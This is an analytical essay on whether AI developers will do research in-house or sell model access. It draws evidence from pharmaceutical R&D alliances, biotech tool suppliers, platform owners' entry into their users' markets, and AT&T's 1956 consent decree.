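For many tasks, open models' lag behind closed ones no longer matters. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) concludes that both kinds of model can do software tasks that would take a person less than eight hours, and that open models reach longer tasks about 4.4 months after closed ones. Mozilla campaigns for open models, but *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) also finds that the best open models can now do many of the coding and agent tasks behind Anthropic's rapid growth. A lag of a few months is no great handicap to a team studying a question that nobody else has asked, though it could decide a race to patent the same molecule.

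Scientists have been moving towards open models. *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?* (2026) examined research papers that use language models. Among papers that used only one model family, the share using OpenAI's GPT fell from 80.9% in 2023 to 44.2% in 2026, while the share using Qwen, a mostly open-weight Chinese family, reached 22.0%. Many of these papers may study the models themselves, so the figures reflect which models researchers have available but don't measure how much research the models do.

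Price is part of the attraction. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) cites one programmer's estimate that an hour of AI-assisted coding costs about $10 with a leading American model and less than 50 cents with DeepSeek's. It also cites evidence that American firms are moving work to Chinese models to save money.

Spending has shifted to open models much less than usage has. Times Higher Education reports that on one large gateway, a service that passes customers' requests to many models, open models account for 29% of usage but under 4% of spending. Customers there pay roughly ten times as much per unit of use for closed models. Some of them must think the better model is worth the price, at least for their hardest work, so open models have not made frontier models irrelevant.

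Switching between suppliers spreads access even among people who use only closed models, because a developer that raises its prices or restricts its model risks losing them. Silicon Continent's *Three theses on AI value capture* argues that competition between similar models leaves most of the new value with users, however much they would be willing to pay. The scaffolds around models are also easy to replace, according to Times Higher Education, and Moonshot advertises Kimi K3 as a replacement for the models in American companies' tools. But Hydari and Muzaffar warn that a firm's business may not carry over to a new supplier even if its technical connection does. A firm has more to lose by leaving if it tunes its product to the behavior of one supplier's agent or depends on that agent to send it customers.

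All these lags compare open models with closed models that the public can use. If a company's own researchers get a model three months before its release, an open model that is 93 days behind the public version is about six months behind the one those researchers are using. If some open-weight developers train on the outputs of closed models, as OpenAI has accused DeepSeek of doing, a company that stopped selling its best model would also slow those developers down, and the lag would probably grow.

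## Evidence from drug companies and their technology suppliers

Genetic engineering developed largely outside the companies that sold medicines. By 1980, university scientists and a few start-ups knew how to make human proteins in bacteria, while large drug companies had the trial staff, factories and sales forces. The two sides had to work out who would do the research and who would own the results, as AI developers and laboratories are doing now. Economists now have decades of contracts and drug projects to study.

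### How drug companies came to buy research

The National Academies' *Sources of Medical Technology* (1995) counts more than a thousand biotechnology firms founded within about ten years, most of them in the early 1980s. Professors started many of them to exploit a discovery, and the firms' main asset was their researchers' knowledge. A drug company that wanted this knowledge could pay a firm to do research and share the results (an alliance), buy the right to use a discovery (a licence), or buy the whole firm.

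Large companies came to depend on such deals from the 1990s. The Century of Biology's *AI Versus Eroom's Law*, an essay by an investor in biotechnology start-ups, gives several reasons. Institutional shareholders wanted higher dividends and share buybacks. R&D was yielding fewer new drugs per dollar, and mergers between drug companies had not fixed that. Meanwhile, the biotechnology firms had matured enough to supply good drug candidates. Drug companies have spent over $1 trillion on mergers and acquisitions since 2010. Firms with R&D budgets under $200 million and sales under $500 million now account for about two thirds of Phase 1 trial submissions. (Phase 1 trials are the first tests in people.)

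Much drug research has moved out of the large companies, but the most expensive stages have stayed with them, and the cost of each stage helps explain why. According to a 2024 report for the US government that the essay cites, work before human trials makes up 7% of the out-of-pocket cost of developing a drug, while the three phases of human trials make up about 68%. Studies after approval cost more than three times as much as the work before trials. One Phase 3 trial, the large kind that usually precedes approval, costs around $90 million. A start-up can raise enough money for discovery and an early trial, then sell the drug to a company that can afford the rest.

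Drug companies also influence what others research through what they choose to buy. They showed little interest in buying obesity treatments, so investors avoided start-ups that wanted to develop them. Two large companies, Eli Lilly and Novo Nordisk, ended up developing the breakthrough products themselves. The essay calls obesity treatments the biggest product opportunity in the industry's history. It also quotes the legal scholar Joanna Shepherd, who wrote that internal R&D is no longer even an important source of drug innovation, but the obesity drugs are a large exception.

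Buying research from other firms has not visibly made drug R&D more productive. The number of new drugs approved per billion dollars of R&D has halved roughly every nine years since 1950, and it kept falling as biotechnology grew. This doesn't show that buying was a mistake, because the number might have fallen faster if drug companies had kept everything in-house. But the popularity of buying is not much evidence that it works better than in-house research.

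### What drug companies kept for themselves

In a 1990 study, the economist Gary Pisano found that drug companies were more likely to do biotechnology research themselves when few outside firms could do it. This fits Williamson's account of hold-up, because a company with only one or two possible suppliers is in a weak position when a contract needs changing.

Jungbauer, Nicholson and colleagues (2021), in *The Organization of Innovation*, found another motive for developing drugs in-house. A new drug can take sales from a company's existing drugs, and developing it in-house gives the company more control over how closely it competes with them. That control is worth more when the existing drugs are more profitable. In the late 1990s and early 2000s, for example, AstraZeneca began developing 20 new cancer drugs, all in-house, and five new biotechnology drugs, all through outside firms. It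 had filed for nine patents on cancer drugs in the previous decade and held none on biotechnology drugs. This pattern fits the theory, but AstraZeneca would have made the same choices if it had lacked people who understood biotechnology.

An AI developer's main product is its model. The same motive would lead it to keep AI R&D in-house, since an outsider's better training method could end up in a competing model. It would have less reason to worry about outsiders doing drug research, because a new medicine wouldn't compete with its model.

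Drug companies could also bring outside research in-house by buying the firm that did it. *The outsourcing of R&D through acquisitions in the pharmaceutical industry* (Higgins and Rodriguez, 2006) examined 160 acquisitions from 1994 to 2001. Companies whose own research had become less productive were more likely to buy other firms. On average, the buyers' shareholders gained, and they gained more when the buyer already had access to information about the target's research. These gains reflect the stock market's reaction to the deal, which is only a forecast of how well the research will turn out. Still, the finding suggests that an AI developer whose model many laboratories use could have an advantage in choosing which of them to buy, if its contracts let it learn enough about their work.

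### Who controls a joint project

Aghion and Tirole's theory predicts that a research firm short of cash may lose ownership of its work even when it would be the better owner. Lerner and Merges tested this on 200 biotechnology alliances from 1980 to 1995. For each contract, they counted how many of 25 rights went to the financing firm, usually a drug company. These rights included managing the clinical trials, manufacturing the drug, owning the patents and delaying publications. They then compared the count with each side's finances.

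Research firms with more cash tended to give up fewer rights (the correlation was −0.21, where −1 is a perfect inverse relationship and 0 is none). In a regression that controlled for patents and stock market conditions, an extra $100 million of shareholders' equity was associated with about one fewer right for the financing firm. That is a modest effect, because $100 million was a large sum for these firms. Repligen, one of the better-financed ones, had $41 million in total assets. The regression explained only about 5% of the variation between contracts, so control depended mostly on other factors.

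Wealthier firms may also have had better science, which would have helped them raise money and bargain. The case studies give some reason to think money itself mattered. ImmuLogic, which was developing allergy drugs, considered an alliance in March 1991 but feared that a drug company would draw out the negotiations until ImmuLogic was almost out of cash. It first sold shares to the public, then signed with Marion Merrell Dow in December, keeping an equal role in planning the American marketing.

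ALZA, a drug-delivery company, negotiated from the opposite position in January 1978. It had little more than $1 million in the bank and was spending $2 million a month more than it took in. The Swiss company Ciba-Geigy got eight of the eleven seats on ALZA's board, 80% of the votes, and the power to block alliances with anyone else. But ALZA's researchers went around Ciba-Geigy's managers or ignored their instructions. Ciba-Geigy had bought nearly every formal right but got little control over the laboratory's work, and after almost four years of disputes it sold its shares back to ALZA. An AI developer that bought a laboratory could have the same trouble with the laboratory's scientists, though probably less if the developer's own models did most of the research.

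Repligen's 1992 alliance with Eli Lilly, on a treatment for inflammation after heart attacks, divided the rights mostly by skill. Lilly controlled marketing, and Repligen had much of the control over developing the main drug. Both wanted to control manufacturing. Repligen won that control by accepting a royalty of 5% of sales, lower than first planned, and agreeing to supply the drug for about 15% of the sales price. On sales of $100 million, with production costs of $10 million, Repligen would have earned $5 million in royalties and another $5 million in manufacturing profit. A royalty rate alone can therefore be a poor guide to how much of a discovery's value each side gets.

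Lilly extended the project in June 1995 and withdrew three months later, citing changed priorities. In the sample of 200, financing firms usually had the right to shelve a project. For each of the other 24 rights, at least 86% of the contracts that gave it to the financing firm also gave that firm the right to shelve. A research firm could keep its patents and laboratory and still be unable to make its partner go ahead with a project. An AI developer with a similar right could shelve a discovery that would compete with one of its own projects.

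Two results fit Aghion and Tirole's theory poorly. Financing firms got more rights in early-stage projects, even though that is when the research firm's effort should be hardest to specify in a contract and ownership should motivate it most. Research firms with more patents relevant to the project gave up more rights if they were short of money, but fewer if they were well financed. Lerner and Merges say this raises doubts about whether the alliances maximise the two sides' joint gain. Bargaining power seems to have mattered more than the theory allows.

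### Whether partnered projects do better

*Firm Boundaries, Technological Relevance, and the Rate of Project Development* (2005) followed 2,114 drug projects from 1980 to 2003. It estimated the chance that a project still under way would succeed in a given period. That chance was higher for drugs that firms developed in alliances, and especially for licensed drugs close to the buyer's own expertise. But drugs that failed took longer to fail in alliances.

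Alliances can have a higher success rate than in-house projects but still spend more on failures for each drug that reaches the market, because their failures last longer. In an invented example, 10 of 100 in-house projects succeed, and each failure costs $5 million a year for four years. The 90 failures cost $1,800 million, or $180 million per success. If 13 of 100 alliance projects succeed but each failure lasts six years at the same annual cost, the 87 failures cost $2,610 million, or about $201 million per success.

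Alliances could have the higher success rate without improving drugs. Companies choose which outside projects to license, often after seeing some results, whereas their in-house totals include early ideas that nobody would have licensed. A small firm also has a reason to continue a doubtful project while its partner is paying, and the partner may find it more awkward to end a contract than to cancel a project of its own.

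If AI developers resemble the drug companies in the study, those that want to buy discoveries rather than make them will do best with projects they have the expertise to judge. A developer with no chemists would be at a disadvantage in choosing molecules unless its model could judge them.

### Companies that sold research tools

Biotechnology firms with one or two drugs to sell are more like an AI developer's customers than like the developer. Companies that sell research tools to many drug companies are more similar to the developer, because they also have to choose between serving other people's research and doing their own.

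*A roadmap for AI disruption in drug discovery* (2026), an essay by people who work in this part of the industry, explains that an inventor of a new way to measure cells often can't show what it is worth without selling it on a large scale. The inventor may not be free to sell it, because someone else holds a broader patent on the method. Many firms with such methods therefore use them to find drug targets, and move into drug development as fast as they can so that investors will value them for their medicines. One of the essay's examples is Nucleome Therapeutics, which has patents on a method for mapping how DNA folds.

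The tool suppliers below took different routes.

| Company | What it sold to others | What it did about drugs |
|---|---|---|
| Incyte | Subscriptions to a database of gene sequences | Closed the database business and became a drug company |
| Human Genome Sciences | Access to its gene discoveries | Developed its own drugs |
| Adimab | Discovery of antibodies to order | Stayed a supplier |
| Regeneron | Licences to mice that make human antibodies | Developed its own drugs as well |
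| Schrödinger | Software that predicts how molecules behave | Developed its own drugs as well, then stopped taking new ones into trials alone |

Incyte, founded in 1991, sold drug companies early access to information about human genes. The publicly funded Human Genome Project then released much of the same information for free. Incyte hired a team of chemists from DuPont's former drug business in the early 2000s and gave up its database business in 2004. American regulators approved its first drug, the blood-cancer treatment ruxolitinib, in 2011, and the drug now earns billions of dollars a year. Ruxolitinib came from the new chemists, not the database, so Incyte's move is better described as a change of business than as a supplier using its own tool.

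Human Genome Sciences used its gene data to find a protein that keeps certain immune cells alive. It developed an antibody against the protein, which American regulators approved for lupus in 2011, 19 years after the company was founded. GSK, its partner on the drug, bought the company the next year for about $3.6 billion. One important medicine in two decades was a slow return for a firm that began with one of the largest collections of human genes in the world. The collection gave it a head start on finding targets, which is the cheapest part of developing a drug.

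Both companies could afford to change because they had raised large sums during the stock-market boom around 2000. Without that money, they would probably have closed or been sold when their data lost value.

Adimab, founded in 2007, uses yeast cells to find antibodies that bind to a customer's chosen target. It charges fees, milestone payments, and royalties on sales. It has kept drug development out of the main company and pursued some of its ideas through separate companies, such as Adagio Therapeutics, which worked on Covid-19 antibodies. This arrangement has let it work with many drug companies that might not tell a competitor their targets. Through royalties, it also shares in the sales of successful drugs without paying for their trials.

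Regeneron, by contrast, was founded as a drug developer in 1988 and built mice with human immune genes for its own research. In 2007 it licensed the mice to AstraZeneca and Astellas, and that year Sanofi agreed to fund much of its antibody research in exchange for a share in the resulting drugs. Regeneron could sell access to the mice without giving up much, because different laboratories can use the same mice to pursue different targets. It became one of the few biotechnology start-ups to reach a value of more than $100 billion.

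Regeneron benefited from starting when trials were much cheaper. According to The Century of Biology, its co-founder George Yancopoulos has said that trials cost $10,000 per patient when the company started and can now cost as much as $500,000. At those rates, a 500-patient trial would have cost $5 million then and could cost as much as $250 million now. A tool supplier that wanted to copy Regeneron today would need far more money before its first sale.

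### Schrödinger's change of plan

Schrödinger, founded in 1990, is the most similar of these companies to an AI developer. It sells software that combines physics and machine learning to predict how well a molecule will work, and it has also used the software to design drugs. Its chief executive, Ramy Farid, compared the company to the film studio Pixar when he explained the drug work to GEN, a biotechnology news outlet. He likened the drug developers Nimbus and Morphic, and Schrödinger's own later drugs, to *Toy Story*, because they showed sceptical chemists what the software could do.

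Schrödinger has tried almost every arrangement available to a supplier. It licenses its software, designs molecules with partners for fees and a share of later payments, co-founds companies, and until recently ran its own early trials. Novartis agreed to pay it $150 million upfront and up to $2.3 billion more if joint projects reached set goals (Schrödinger, 2024). Novartis took a larger software licence at the same time, so competition from Schrödinger's own drugs evidently did not put it off.

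Schrödinger's own trials went less well. In August 2025 it stopped developing a leukaemia drug after concluding that the drug had contributed to two patients' deaths (Schrödinger, 2025). Oncology Pipeline reported that the company's shares fell by 13% and that it had two drugs left in trials. In November, the company said it would finish the early trials of those two but did not intend to take any more drugs into trials on its own (Schrödinger, *Third Quarter Total Revenue of $54.3 Million, Software Revenue of $40.9 Million*, 2025). It expected this change and earlier cuts to save about $70 million. In January, it listed finding partners for the two drugs among its goals for the year (Schrödinger, 2026).

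Schrödinger's accounts show why this was attractive. In the first nine months of 2025, software brought in $130.2 million and cost $37.7 million to provide. Drug discovery brought in $38.4 million from partners and cost $45.7 million, excluding spending on the company's own drugs, which is part of a $131.7 million R&D budget. The company lost $135.8 million over the period. Its drug income is also uneven, because upfront payments and sales of stakes in partner companies are irregular. It received $48.8 million from selling such stakes in the first nine months of 2024 and nothing in the same months of 2025.

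Schrödinger gave up running trials but still designs drugs. Some of the best results from its software have come from drugs that others now own. In 2023, Takeda bought a psoriasis drug from Nimbus, which Schrödinger co-founded, and has since reported positive results from two Phase 3 trials. In 2026, Lilly acquired a blood-cancer drug that Schrödinger had discovered with Ajax, another company it co-founded. A supplier can evidently do valuable discovery work and leave the trials to someone else, although the buyer then gets much of the profit.

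Mixing the businesses also had a drawback outside the laboratory. Hunterbrook's *Schrödinger* quotes an outsider who found the combination of software, new companies and in-house drugs confusing. Software investors want steady sales, while drug investors accept years of losses for a chance at a large success. A company that does both may find it hard to satisfy either group.

### What went with integration

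Falling prices for their tools pushed companies towards making drugs. Incyte made this move after much of its data became free. The same may now be happening in molecular design. *A roadmap for AI disruption in drug discovery* describes it as gradually becoming a commodity, as suppliers sell designs for a fee and others publish their software. Customers like paying a fee because these deals are quick to agree and usually don't restrict how they use the result. As design becomes a commodity, prices fall for all but the best suppliers.

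A supplier with a tool that is unusually good at one kind of problem has a different reason to integrate. If it sells access to everyone, it gives up its advantage in that area, but if it keeps the tool to itself, it loses the fees from the tool's other uses. The essay recommends putting each promising drug into a separate company with its own specialist managers, as Schrödinger did with its co-founded firms. The supplier can then keep selling the tool while owning part of the drug. The conflict remains, though, because the supplier still chooses which projects get its best people and newest software.

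Trial costs, by contrast, discouraged suppliers from developing drugs themselves. Schrödinger still had $401 million in cash and securities when it decided to stop taking new drugs into trials alone, but each new drug would have needed tens of millions of dollars before anyone knew whether it worked. Other suppliers have integrated into cheaper stages. Illumina, which makes DNA-sequencing machines, now sells large sets of cell data to drug companies, and according to the essay, more toolmakers are likely to set up divisions that sell findings about diseases. Toolmakers that do this compete with customers that buy machines to produce such data themselves.

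The same pressures would lead an AI developer to do the stages of drug discovery that come before clinical trials in-house. Open-weight models lower the price it can charge for access to its own models, as free gene data did for Incyte's database, and its newest model may be much better than the ones it sells. But in clinical trials, an AI company would pay as much per patient as anyone else.

### Where the comparison breaks down

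Adimab's yeast can find antibodies but can't write software or check a proof. A company with such a narrow tool must either enter the drug business to do its own research or depend on drug companies. A frontier model is useful in thousands of fields, so its developer can prove the model's worth to investors by selling it to programmers and doesn't need a successful drug. The developer can also leave drug discovery to others and still earn a great deal from everything else.

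Generality has been a weakness in drug discovery itself. *A roadmap for AI disruption in drug discovery* criticises BenevolentAI, an early AI drug company, for technology so broad that it was hard to know when it would work. The essay prefers companies that specialise in a few diseases. That is the strategy of Relation, a company the essay says it does not speak for, but the criticism is still a fair warning to a developer that would choose among many possible drug projects with little experience of any. The essay doubts that start-ups can automate science in general, and expects partnerships between companies such as OpenAI or Anthropic and suppliers of laboratory robots to do so.

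A general model could also take on more stages of drug development than any earlier tool. Gene data helped choose a target, and then chemists and trial managers took over. A general model might help choose the target, design the molecule, plan the trial and draft the application to the regulator, although someone would still have to recruit and treat the patients. The gain from having one owner for all these stages could then be larger than it was for Incyte or Schrödinger.

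Most of the research firms that Lerner and Merges studied were also much poorer than their partners, and the poorest gave up the most control. But a frontier developer that allies with a small laboratory brings both the technology and the money. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in a single quarter of 2026, whereas Repligen had $33 million in cash when it negotiated with Lilly. If the pattern in those contracts holds, developers will get more control over joint projects than biotechnology firms did, at least when their partner is not a large drug company.

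Drug research could move out of the large companies largely because patents make a molecule much safer to sell than most discoveries. Patents are less useful for a better way to train a model or run a factory, which its owner can use in secret. Drug companies' reliance on outside research is therefore weak evidence that AI R&D or industrial research will spread in the same way, and the pressure to keep discoveries in-house should be stronger in those fields.

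Customers of laboratory tools also find it harder to change supplier. *A roadmap for AI disruption in drug discovery* notes that a study of hundreds of patients may last for years, and changing the measuring method partway through can distort the results. This has protected the cell-analysis company 10x Genomics from competitors. Customers of AI models can often switch far more easily, so developers have less secure income from selling access and perhaps more reason to look for profits elsewhere.

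The best-known cases are also a misleading sample, because people remember companies like Regeneron that succeeded. If forty tool suppliers had tried to become drug companies and three had managed it, most histories of the industry would include those three, but almost none would mention the other thirty-seven. Few of the thousand biotechnology firms from the 1980s are well known today. The five suppliers in the table can therefore show how integration happens and what makes it expensive, but not how often it is profitable. Estimating that would require following every company that sold a discovery tool in a year such as 1995, including those that closed before they had a drug to test.

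## Evidence from technology platforms that entered their users' markets

Incyte and Schrödinger sold their tools to one industry. Apple, Amazon and Intel are more like the developer of a general AI model because they own platforms, which are products that thousands of firms in many industries build on. A platform's owner can wait to see what other firms build and then offer the same thing. Several studies have measured how those firms respond.

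### Why an owner enters, and why it may promise not to

A platform owner usually charges a fee to the firms that build on its platform, so it already profits when they succeed. But the fee isn't tailored to each product. Zhu and Liu (2018) explain in *Competing with Complementors* that Amazon sets its commission by product category, from 6% for computers to 45% for accessories to its own Kindle readers. Amazon can't easily negotiate a separate rate for each of millions of products, and a higher rate for everyone would raise prices and drive sellers to eBay or Walmart. By selling a popular product itself, Amazon can take more of the profit from that product without changing the fee on others. An AI developer's price per token is just as poorly tailored to individual uses.

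The drawback of entry is that other firms may stop building. Suppose a firm can create a product with sales of 100, and the platform owner charges a 20% fee on those sales. Once the product exists, the owner can spend 15 on a copy and take 60 of the sales. It then earns 60 − 15 + 8 = 53 instead of 20, where the 8 is its fee on the firm's remaining sales of 40.

| What the product costs the firm to create | If the owner stays out | If the owner copies it |
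|---|---|---|
| 40 | Firm earns 40, owner earns 20 | Firm loses 8, owner earns 53 |
| 10 | Firm earns 70, owner earns 20 | Firm earns 22, owner earns 53 |

A firm that has to spend 40 to create a product won't do it if it expects the platform owner to copy it, so the owner gets nothing. The owner would do better to promise to stay out of the market, but the promise is hard to believe because the owner gains 33 by breaking it once the firm has spent its money. If the product costs only 10, the firm creates it even when it expects a copy, so the owner has no reason to make the promise.

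Intel's processors are useless without compatible software, circuit boards and devices, and other companies had to invest heavily to make these. Gawer and Henderson (2007), in *Platform Owner Entry and Innovation in Complementary Markets*, studied how Intel chose which of these markets to enter. Intel believed it lacked the abilities to enter them all, so it needed many other companies to do so, although they had good reason to fear that it would later squeeze their profits. According to Zhu and Liu's summary of the findings, Intel competed with these companies only where their products contained new interfaces, the points at which other products connect to the platform. Control of an interface affects everyone who builds on it, so Intel had more reason to own an interface than, say, a video game.

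Intel also organised itself to try to make its restraint believable. It had a laboratory that did not need to make a profit encourage outside development, and left competing for profit to separate business units. The laboratory's staff had little reason to undermine other companies' products, because their own success depended on them. An AI developer could do something similar by putting its drug programme in a separate company that cannot see customers' records. This is a weaker commitment than a contract, because the owner can reorganise whenever it likes. Hydari and Muzaffar give ChatGPT plugins as an example of a programme that the owner can end on its own. OpenAI invited companies such as Wolfram, which makes mathematical software, to build plugins in 2023 and later discontinued plugins altogether.

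### What Amazon chose to sell

Selling on Amazon takes little investment, which puts most sellers in the second row of the table. In June 2013, Zhu and Liu recorded 163,853 products that only outside sellers offered, in categories such as toys, electronics and sports equipment. Ten months later, Amazon had begun selling 4,852 of them, or 3%.

Amazon was more likely to enter the market for a product that sold well and had a high price. The odds of entry were 25% higher for products with an average customer rating above four stars than for products with no ratings. Doubling the number of competing outside sellers raised the odds by 22%, probably because a product that many firms sell is easy to obtain.

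Amazon tended to avoid products that took more work to sell. Zhu and Liu measured this work by how often sellers answered customers' questions. The odds of Amazon's entry fell by about 10% with each additional answer a month. They can't tell whether Amazon wanted to keep these sellers motivated or didn't want to answer the questions itself. The odds were also 8% lower if the seller paid Amazon to store and ship the product, after controlling for price, popularity and other differences. Amazon already earned more from those sales and had less to gain by taking them over. A developer with a royalty on a laboratory's discoveries would likewise have less reason to compete with it.

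Zhu and Liu matched each product that Amazon entered with a similar one that it did not. Customers benefited from delivery that was $1.84 cheaper on average, while prices were about the same, and the products sold better. The original sellers were 6 percentage points more likely to have dropped the product, although more than 40% of sellers in both groups did so. Sellers who had faced Amazon's entry also cut the number of products they offered by 24.1% relative to other sellers. Amazon had entered only 1.6 of their products on average, so a cut of that size by anyone who sold more than seven would include products that Amazon had not entered.

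An entry rate of 3% can understate the threat to users when most of their profit comes from a few successes, which is much more true of research than of selling toys. Suppose a laboratory runs ten projects that cost 40 each. Nine fail, and the tenth leads to a product with sales of 1,000. After a 20% fee, the laboratory keeps 800 and makes a profit of 400. If the platform owner waits for the success and takes 60% of the product's sales, the laboratory keeps 320 after the fee and loses 80 overall. It would have been better off starting none of the projects, even though the owner entered only one of the ten.

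An important weakness of the study is that Amazon might have found the same products without looking at its sellers' results. Zhu and Liu doubt this, partly because the journalist Brad Stone's interviews with Amazon executives suggest that the company used its marketplace to learn what to sell. They also point out that Amazon's staff wouldn't have needed confidential data, since anyone can read the sales rankings and customer reviews on the website.

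Not every platform owner targets the most successful products. Halckenhaeusser and colleagues found that Apple tends to enter app categories with dissatisfied users, little innovation and a few dominant firms, according to *Sherlocking* (Leyden, 2026). This is closer to Intel's practice of entering markets when it was unhappy with what other companies offered.

### How app makers responded to a threat

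Firms that build on a platform may change their plans before its owner enters their market. Wen and Zhu (2019), in *Threat of platform-owner entry and complementor responses*, looked for this among makers of apps for Android, Google's operating system for phones. They used Apple's releases as a sign that Google might enter a market. Google introduced 84% of the 31 kinds of app or feature that Apple introduced on its own phones from 2007 to 2015, usually after Apple did. When Apple released a podcast app, for example, makers of Android podcast apps had reason to expect one from Google.

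Wen and Zhu compared threatened apps with others in the same category. The threatened app makers reduced innovation on those apps by 5.1% and raised their prices by 1.8%, apparently to earn what they could while they still had the market. They shifted their effort to other work, with 4% more updates to their unthreatened apps and 3% to 10% more new apps. An earlier version of the study, *How Do Complementors Respond to the Threat of Platform Owner Entry?* (2016), found that app makers cut innovation on the affected apps further after Google entered their market.

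App makers with popular products instead increased innovation, by 7.8% on threatened apps and by 15% on others. Wen and Zhu had predicted this, reasoning that a firm with many users might compete successfully if Google entered its market, or persuade Google to buy it.

If laboratories respond in the same way, small ones will leave the fields they expect an AI developer to enter, while large drug companies speed up. Those exits could be useful where a dozen laboratories are pursuing the same protein, just as it may have been useful for fewer developers to work on Android flashlight apps. But they would be harmful if the AI developer never entered the field. Google had not entered about five of the 31 markets by the time of the study, and needlessly abandoning a field of medical research would do more harm than leaving a podcast app out of date.

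The percentages are small and come from only three of the 31 cases: flashlights, podcasts and a feature that locks a phone to a single app. A laboratory that has spent years breeding mice with scarred lungs cannot switch projects in weeks, as app makers can, so it may be slower to leave a threatened field and more reluctant to enter one.

### When entry brought more innovation

Google released Google Photos, an app that stores and organises pictures, in 2015. *Does Platform Owner's Entry Crowd Out Innovation?* (Foerderer, Kude and colleagues, 2018) tracked 6,620 apps and found that major updates became 9.6% more likely for photography apps than for similar apps in other categories. App makers also released more new photography apps. Many theories had predicted that makers of other photography apps would give up.

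The evidence from Forderer and colleagues fits better with a spillover of attention than with app makers racing to stay ahead of Google, an explanation they found little support for. Google's app seems to have got people interested in photography apps generally, and some of them tried other products too. Larger app makers with a wider range of products gained the most.

The studies of Android each cover only a few markets, and their results seem to contradict each other. Leyden studied 22 cases in which Apple entered a market between September 2016 and April 2021. App makers call this "Sherlocking" because Apple built the functions of Watson, an outside search app, into its own product, Sherlock. Leyden used app descriptions to measure how similar apps were to Apple's product, and compared them with similar apps in Google's store, which Apple's entry did not directly affect.

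On average, the number of new outside apps fell by about 22% after Apple entered, but existing apps did not become noticeably more likely to leave. More of them began to charge, although Apple's product was usually free. The effects varied widely across markets, and in many Leyden could detect none. Interest, as measured by new ratings, grew for outside apps that differed from Apple's product. For its closest competitors, the gain faded and may have reversed. A study of a single market could therefore correctly find either that entry helps outsiders or that it hurts them.

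Price rises also depended on how Apple entered. Ten of the 22 cases were separate apps that users could choose to download, and twelve were features built into the operating system, which every user got automatically. Price rises were about twelve times as large after the built-in features as after the separate apps. An AI developer can similarly sell a separate product for chemists or add the same abilities to the model that every customer uses. A firm that sells chemistry software on top of the model can compete with a separate product, but everyone who might buy its software would already have a built-in version.

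Firms also have more options if they already sell elsewhere. *Competing with the platform* (Kapacinskaite and Mostajabi, 2024) examined Apple's 2017 release of Files, a document management app. According to Leyden's account of the study, firms that sold only through Apple's store worked harder on their affected apps, while those that also sold through Google's store moved their effort there.

### Granting access without giving up control

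Kevin Boudreau (2010), in *Open Platform Strategies and Innovation*, distinguished between letting outside firms build on a platform and giving up control over the platform itself. He studied handheld computers from 1990 to 2004, when companies such as Palm owned the operating systems and could license them to other device makers. Some owners also gave outsiders a say in the operating system.

Granting more access sped up the release of new devices by up to five times. Giving up some control also helped, but the additional effect was about a tenth as large. For AI, API access is the closest equivalent to a licence, and publishing a model's weights is the most complete way to give up control. Boudreau's result suggests that a developer can get most of the benefit of outside invention by selling access while keeping control of the model.

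That may not hold for every kind of research. Device makers needed an operating system that worked, and seldom had to rewrite it. A laboratory may need to retrain a model on its own results, or to run the same version for five years to keep a long study consistent, and only control over the model guarantees either. Boudreau also counted new devices without measuring their quality or originality. The device makers he studied could usually rely on their licences, whereas a customer that pays by the token has no assurance of access to next year's model.

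### Research inside AT&T

Bell Labs, the research arm of the telephone company AT&T, is a well-known case of research inside a dominant firm. Its scientists invented the transistor in 1947 and the first practical silicon solar cell in 1954. AT&T could afford this research because it had a monopoly on most American telephone service, and regulators set prices that covered its costs. Many of the inventions were useful outside telephony, but AT&T held the patents.

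In 1949 the US government sued AT&T for shutting other manufacturers out of the market for telephone equipment. AT&T's local telephone companies bought nearly all their equipment from its subsidiary, Western Electric. The two sides settled in January 1956 with a court order known as a consent decree. AT&T kept Western Electric, but had to license all its existing patents to American companies without royalties and stay out of businesses other than telecommunications.

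*How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation* (Martin Watzinger, Thomas Fackler and colleagues, 2020) examines how other companies used the 7,820 patents. New patents have to cite the earlier ones they build on, so the paper compares citations to AT&T's patents with citations to similar patents that the decree did not cover. Over the first five years, other companies' citations to AT&T's patents rose by 17% relative to the comparison group. Young and small companies accounted for most of the increase.

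All of the increase came from outside telecommunications. Makers of telephone equipment could now use AT&T's patents for free too, but they had almost nobody to sell to because the main buyer still bought from Western Electric. Free access to a dominant firm's discoveries therefore did little for its direct competitors as long as it controlled their customers.

The ban on entering other businesses complicates the result, because electronics companies could build on AT&T's work knowing that AT&T would not follow them into the market, the kind of assurance that Intel had trouble giving. But the ban should also have encouraged inventors who built on the comparison patents, so it probably doesn't explain much of the 17%.

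For AI, the case suggests that a company can be very good at making discoveries and still leave many of their uses unexplored. It also shows the limits of spreading research through patents. Companies could start work as soon as they had a licence because a patent describes the invention, but an AI developer that keeps a training method secret has published nothing to license. The decree also covered only existing patents, whereas a developer that expected to have to give away its future discoveries might invest less in making them.

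### What carries over to research

Amazon entered after its sellers had shown that a product was popular, and the sellers kept what they had earned until then. In research, an AI developer could enter a customer's market before the customer has sold anything. If a laboratory and the developer whose AI it uses are both looking for a molecule that acts on the same protein, and the developer files its patent first, the laboratory may get nothing for years of work. Wen and Zhu's evidence on responses to the threat of entry is therefore more relevant to research than most of the evidence on what happens after entry.

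Amazon learned from its sales figures what people wanted to buy. An AI developer can learn something more valuable from laboratories' questions, such as which approaches to a disease look promising, if its contracts let it learn from them. Rival retailers could also have used Amazon's rankings, which were public, but only the supplier of a model could see its customers' questions.

Zhu and Liu suggest that sellers hide such information by concealing their suppliers, or by raising prices so that a product looks less popular. A laboratory could divide its questions among several models, or mix in questions about proteins it doesn't care about. Both would cost it money and make the models less helpful, since none would have the whole problem.

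Customers would also find it harder to tell whether a developer has kept a promise. A seller can see on the product page that Amazon has started to compete. A laboratory that loses a race to a developer can't tell whether the developer learned from its questions or had the same idea independently. Independent discovery is quite likely when thousands of agents are working on well-known diseases, so customers might suspect a developer that kept its promise or trust one that didn't. A promise to stay out of a field would be easier to check than a promise not to learn from customers, because a single patent application in that field could show that the developer had broken it.

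Google Photos helped its competitors only because people heard about it. A developer that publishes a mathematical proof may likewise draw other mathematicians to the subject, and a successful drug can persuade investors to fund other treatments for the same disease. A developer that secretly uses a better manufacturing process creates no such interest. Even a published discovery does not help a laboratory that was seeking the same patent, much as Apple's closest competitors did not gain from its entry.

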